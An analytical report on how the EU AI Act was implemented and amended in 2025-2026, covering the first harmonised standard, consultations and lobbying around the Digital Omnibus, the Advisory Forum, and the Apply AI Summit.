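### One harmonised standard so far

By late October 2026 the AI Act had one harmonised standard, EN 18286. It sets out how providers of AI systems should run their quality management, the internal procedures that keep their products in line with the law. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July as the first of a broader set.

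The European Commission reviews a standard against the Act before listing it in the Official Journal, so the presumption of compliance did not take effect at once. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July 2026 and its start as a harmonised standard to 14 October. A company that follows EN 18286 must still find its own way to show that its training data are good enough or that a human can properly oversee the system.

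The review of this first standard took about three months. At that pace, CEN and CENELEC would have to finish the others by the end of August 2027 for the Commission to list them before the Annex III duties start. Finishing that late would leave companies almost no time to apply them. If the two bodies meet their own target of late 2026, they will have most of a year to spare, but they have missed targets before.

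The Omnibus also obliges the Commission to request further standards that would let a manufacturer comply with the AI Act and the product safety law that applies to its products at the same time. These standards would be useful to manufacturers, but they add work for the standardisation organisations, whose delays were the reason for the Omnibus.

The AI standards have drawn complaints about transparency as well as speed. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions, asked the Commission to make their development more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Using a small drafting group may be the quickest way to finish the late standards, but it makes it harder for outsiders to follow how they are written.

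The Commission must publish guidelines on combining the Act with product safety law by 1 August 2027. Its guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale, including a template for the monitoring plan, is due by 2 September 2027. If the Commission publishes the template on that date, a maker of hiring software will receive it three months before it must have a plan.

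## Stakeholder input on the Omnibus and the Alliance's part in it

The Apply AI Alliance opened too late to contribute much to the Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus. It launched on 8 October 2025, three weeks into the call for evidence, which closed on 14 October. Members could still respond to the call, but they would have done so separately, on the Commission's consultation website. After the call closed, they could post papers on the Alliance's platform, but officials had only about five weeks to read them before the Commission published the proposal on 19 November. The planned cycle of sectoral workshops and an annual gathering could hardly have produced anything in that time.

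The negotiations between Parliament and the Council were a better opportunity because they lasted until May 2026, long enough to hold a workshop and pass on the results.

### How the Commission collected views before the proposal

In the staff document published with the proposal, the European Commission describes the consultations it relied on. These are the ones that dealt with the AI Act:

| Channel | Dates in 2025 | Who took part |
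|---|---|---|
| Consultation on the Apply AI Strategy | 9 April to 4 June | 230 responses, plus 287 to a parallel call for evidence |
| Panel of small and medium-sized companies | 4 September to 16 October | 106 companies |
| Call for evidence on the Digital Omnibus | 16 September to 14 October | 512 responses |
| Reality check on the AI Act | 16 September | Ten companies, a business association and two civil society organisations |
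| Survey of AI Pact signatories | 16 to 30 September | 44 responses |

The call for evidence and the panel also covered data, cybersecurity and digital identity, so many of the responses were not mainly about AI. The Commission also held "a large number of bilateral meetings" but does not say how many. Those meetings may have mattered more to a large company with a Brussels office than anything in the table.

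In the explanatory memorandum to the Omnibus proposal, the European Commission names the spring consultation on the Apply AI Strategy and mentions the AI Pact and the Service Desk as sources of clarity about the Act, but it does not mention the Alliance. The proposal's recital on AI literacy does refer to the Alliance, as a place for future discussion.

The Commission sought participants for its reality checks, which are meetings with practitioners about how a law works in practice, through the AI Pact, the European Digital Innovation Hubs and a support network for small companies. It did not advertise them through the older European AI Alliance, which had thousands of members. This fits the Strategy's division of labour, under which complaints about regulation belong in the Pact.

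The reality check on the AI Act was a single online meeting of two and a half hours. Participants were allowed to repeat what they heard, but not to name the speakers. The business association estimated that complying with the Act would cost at least €100,000 per high-risk project, and one company put the cost of its AI literacy training at €100,000 to €150,000. Such figures are useful while most of the rules do not yet apply and nobody has real compliance costs to report, but outsiders will find them hard to check because the Commission published them without names or calculations.

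According to the Commission's summary, participants wanted more guidance on what counted as a "sufficient" level of AI literacy. The Commission instead proposed to relieve companies of the AI literacy duty altogether.

Smaller companies also asked mainly for help. In the panel, 33 percent said that templates and toolkits would do most to reduce their burden, 27 percent chose a contact point for free advice, and 23 percent chose staff training. More than 70 percent of the panel came from Greece, Poland and Spain, so it was not representative of European business. But the results were similar in the AI Pact survey, where almost half of the respondents had more than 750 employees and 72 percent saw a central platform for guidance and compliance tools as the most helpful measure. The Commission had opened such a platform, the Service Desk's website, in October. It acknowledged in the staff document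 that changes to the law could not solve many of the problems.

### Who answered the call for evidence

Companies and business associations sent 63 percent of the responses to the call for evidence. NGOs, trade unions and consumer organisations together sent 13 percent. Two thirds of the companies were small or medium-sized, although business associations often speak for large technology firms too.

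The timing of the high-risk rules was the most debated AI topic. Most business respondents wanted to change it, but they disagreed about how. Some asked for a grace period of about a year without penalties. Others wanted the rules to apply only six to 24 months after the harmonised standards had been published. Makers of medical devices, machinery and vehicles were among those who preferred different dates for different sectors. Almost all the NGOs that responded opposed a delay, partly because they thought it would discourage companies about to invest in compliance.

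*Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025), a submission by Liberties, a Berlin-based network of civil liberties groups, blames industry for most of the delay in writing the missing standards. It objects to industry then using that delay as a reason to postpone the law. The complaint is fair when applied to companies whose experts sit on the drafting committees, but it has less force against start-ups that have never taken part.

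Liberties also called the consultation "little more than a box-ticking exercise", because the Commission had left itself so little time to read the answers. EDRi (2025), a network of digital rights organisations, complained in its submission about very short deadlines, reality checks aimed at industry and the lack of impact assessments. Five weeks is a short time to read 512 responses, most with attachments, and revise a legal text, so the Commission must have drafted much of the proposal before the call closed.

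### From a request for more time to a new deadline

The European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025), submitted on the last day of the call, argued on behalf of AI start-ups and small companies that harmonised standards would probably not be ready well before the Annex III deadline of August 2026. Even if the standards came out in the first half of that year, companies would have a couple of months to do work that takes at least 12. The forum therefore asked for a delay of at least 12 to 24 months and early access to near-final drafts of the standards.

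On the same day, ACT | The App Association (2025), which represents small software developers, asked the Commission to consider a pause until guidance and standards were in place. It supported a two-year "stop-the-clock".

The Commission's proposal was closer to the App Association's request, because the proposal made the start of the high-risk rules depend on whether support was available. But the Annex III rules would have started six months after the Commission declared that support was available, so a start-up that needed 12 months to apply a standard would still have been short of time.

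The final law's fixed delays of 16 and 12 months are within the range the European AI Forum had asked for. The final law leaves out the declaration and, with it, the App Association's condition, so the rules will apply even if the standards are late again.

The forum had less success with some of its other requests. It wanted to abolish registration for systems that a provider considers exempt from the high-risk rules. The Commission proposed this, but the legislators rejected it. The forum also wanted the law to presume that a system complies once it has successfully left a regulatory sandbox, but the Commission did not list this measure in the memorandum.

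Some stakeholders on both sides treated the matching requests as evidence of influence. The German AI association KIBV (2026) wrote that several amendments, including the conditional start, "directly respond" to its positions. BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cited reports that the proposal mostly met the demands of large technology companies.

The submission that arrived on 14 October 2025 can hardly have decided the matter by itself, since it repeated what hundreds of others had said and the Commission had several other reasons to act. The Commission already knew that the standards were late. In the spring consultation, 77.5 percent of companies developing AI had said that their main difficulty was the timetable for the high-risk rules, given the missing standards. On 23 October, the member states' heads of government also called for further simplification,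 including of digital law.

The Commission seems to have changed its mind that autumn. Liberties cited a Euronews report of 22 September that the Commission had rejected calls for a pause, but eight weeks later it proposed one. The call for evidence, the governments' request and an unknown number of private meetings all fell within those eight weeks, and the published documents do not show which of them led to the change.

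### Lobbying during the negotiations

The Commission kept taking comments after it published its drafts. The *Consultation submission* by COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, gives 13 March 2026 as the end of the feedback period on the Digital Omnibus. The Council adopted its position on the AI part the same day, so a comment sent at the deadline came too late to affect that position.

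Industry groups wrote to the legislators directly. DIGITALEUROPE, the digital industry's trade association, argued in its February paper *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) for settling the dates first, so that Parliament and the Council could discuss the rest without time pressure. In March, its *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) asked for a separate proposal that would only postpone the deadlines. The signatories pointed out that the EU had done this in 2025 with its sustainability reporting rules, when Parliament approved a delay within about two months of the Commission's proposal.

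Taking the dates out of the main bill was a sensible idea even for people who disliked the rest of industry's programme. It would have spared companies months of uncertainty, but the legislators kept the dates in. The same statement asked them to regulate AI under existing product safety laws for all products that have such laws, but they largely did so only for machinery.

Opponents also put their case in letters and position papers. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, rejected the Commission's claim that the changes were too technical to need an impact assessment. In EDRi's *Open Letter* (2026), published on 15 April, 41 organisations and experts called on the EU institutions to reject the Omnibus altogether.

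The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) had a more formal route than members of the Alliance, who have no right to a written reply from the Commission. According to the EESC's *Digital Omnibus*, the rapporteur for its opinion, Heiko Willems of the Employers' Group, considered the package only a first step but urged the legislators to finish before August. In its written reply, the European Commission (2026) agreed that the AI Act should fit with product safety law and insisted that the postponement "must remain clearly limited in time".

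### The missing Advisory Forum

The AI Act's Advisory Forum did not yet exist while Parliament and the Council were negotiating the Omnibus. The Commission had stopped taking applications in September 2025. If it had chosen the members by the end of that year, they could have advised on the Omnibus during the negotiations.

On 29 April 2026, 30 organisations and five individuals wrote to Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, to complain about the delay. Their letter, published by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2026), describes the Forum as the Act's only formal mechanism for gathering input from different kinds of stakeholders. The signatories argued that without it, discussions took place mainly between the AI Office and the AI Board, where it helps to have contacts in Brussels. They added that the Forum could have advised on changes to the Act and on its timetable.

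EDRi made the better-known complaint about reality checks in the announcement, *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026), not in the letter. It wrote that discussion of the Omnibus had been "limited to 'Reality Checks'" with a small and mostly industrial group. The description of the group is accurate. Two of the 13 or so participants in the AI Act meeting came from civil society, and the Commission defines a reality check as a meeting with businesses to which it may invite others. But EDRi overstated how limited the discussion was, because anyone could answer the call for evidence, and EDRi itself did.

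EDRi's stronger point is about the kind of consultation. A written submission lets an organisation state its position once, but in a standing forum it could have questioned the €100,000 estimate, heard the answer and raised the matter again at the next meeting.

The Commission does not appear to have published a reply to the letter, but it appointed the Forum about five weeks later. On 2 June, ERA Portal Austria (2026) reported that the Forum and the Scientific Panel had been set up and that their members would serve two-year terms. It is unclear whether the letter sped this up.

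The Forum first met on 19 June, three days after Parliament approved the Omnibus. According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), the Commission chose 174 members from more than 700 applications. FRA and the EU's cybersecurity agency have permanent seats, as do the three European standardisation bodies, whose late standards led to the delay.

In *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), ECNL counted 36 non-profit organisations among the 174 members and considered this too few for the balance that the Act requires. ECNL has a member on the Forum and an interest in the question, but its arithmetic is right, since 36 of 174 seats is about 21 percent. That is a larger share than NGOs, unions and consumer groups had in the call for evidence. Academics, several of whom signed the April letter, hold further seats. In July the Forum had neither rules of procedure nor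 co-chairs, so it was too early to say how much the numbers would matter.

### What appeared on the Alliance's platform

Unlike the Forum, the Alliance was open throughout the negotiations. Its public pages from 2026 contain a mixture of announcements, surveys and members' posts.

The European Commission used the news page to announce that the Omnibus would enter into force on 27 July. It also urged companies to sign the code of practice on marking AI-generated content, calling it "a compliance advantage". The Commission was informing Alliance members about the Act, which is useful for companies that do not read the Official Journal, but the Strategy had emphasised members informing the Commission.

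The two surveys come closer to the Alliance's original purpose, though neither was about the Omnibus. In one, the Commission's digital department asked members about the use of AI in healthcare and pharmaceuticals, including its benefits and what makes it possible. The other, carried out with the consultancy PwC, covered how organisations obtain and reuse health data. A hospital could use either survey to report a practical obstacle to officials who work on the subject.

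One member's post on the European Commission's platform discusses the consequences of delaying the Annex III rules. It refers to the agreement on the Omnibus, so it came after the negotiators had made their decision. Nearby posts cover a ruling by Italy's data protection authority, the OECD's work on AI and skills, and a "phase transition" in human civilisation. An official looking for evidence about compliance costs would have to sort through posts on other subjects.

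The news pages contain no workshop report or Commission reply that uses a member's post, and no other published record of either was found. Officials may have read the posts and used them in internal discussions. But members who wrote about the Omnibus have no public document to check for the result, while respondents to the call for evidence can at least find a summary of the arguments in the staff document.

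In its *Call for Partner Events*, the European Commission invited the Alliance's organisations to propose conferences, workshops or hackathons for the European AI Innovation Month, a series of events in autumn 2026 that was to end with the first Apply AI Summit. The suggested subjects included adoption, skills and data, and the deadline was 27 May.

### The Apply AI Summit and the AI Board

The summit took place in Brussels on 17 November 2026. The day before, the European Commission announced in *Commission hosts Apply AI Summit to boost Europe’s AI innovation and uptake* that nearly 1,000 people would attend in person and up to 2,500 more could join online. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, hosted the summit and was to present an award to three start-ups.

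The European Commission published a draft agenda with 16 parallel sessions of 45 minutes each. One of them, "The AI Act and innovation", was scheduled at the same time as the sessions on robotics and healthcare, so companies in those sectors had to choose which to attend. By then the Omnibus had been in force for almost four months, so participants could still have raised problems with guidelines or standards but could not have influenced the new deadlines.

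It is not clear whether this summit was the annual gathering that the Commission had promised the Alliance. Its subject fits, it marked one year of the Apply AI Strategy, and it carried the AI Office's logo. The word "first" also suggests that the Commission plans more summits. But neither the press release nor the event page mentions the Alliance, and people applied for a place through a general registration page, not through the Stakeholders' Catalogue.

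The more important difference is that the Commission was to use the promised annual gathering to present policy measures based on the year's workshops, but the summit's agenda lists no such session. Officials could still have presented such measures in the sectoral sessions. The summit was probably the closest thing to the annual gathering in 2026, but the Commission has not confirmed that it was meant to be one.

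The AI Board met the next day. According to the European Commission's summary, *AI Board holds its tenth meeting*, participants heard remarks about the summit, which the Commission described as showing "the high level of interest and engagement in AI across Europe". The summary does not report any particular request or complaint from the summit. National governments then described their work on the Act, including sandboxes, AI literacy and the appointment of supervisory authorities.

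The Strategy committed the Commission to regularly informing the Board about the Alliance, but the summary does not mention it. The Advisory Forum, which had first met five months earlier, was on the agenda. Its co-chair, Laura Lazaro Cabrera, spoke to the Board about the Forum's work and how the two bodies could cooperate.
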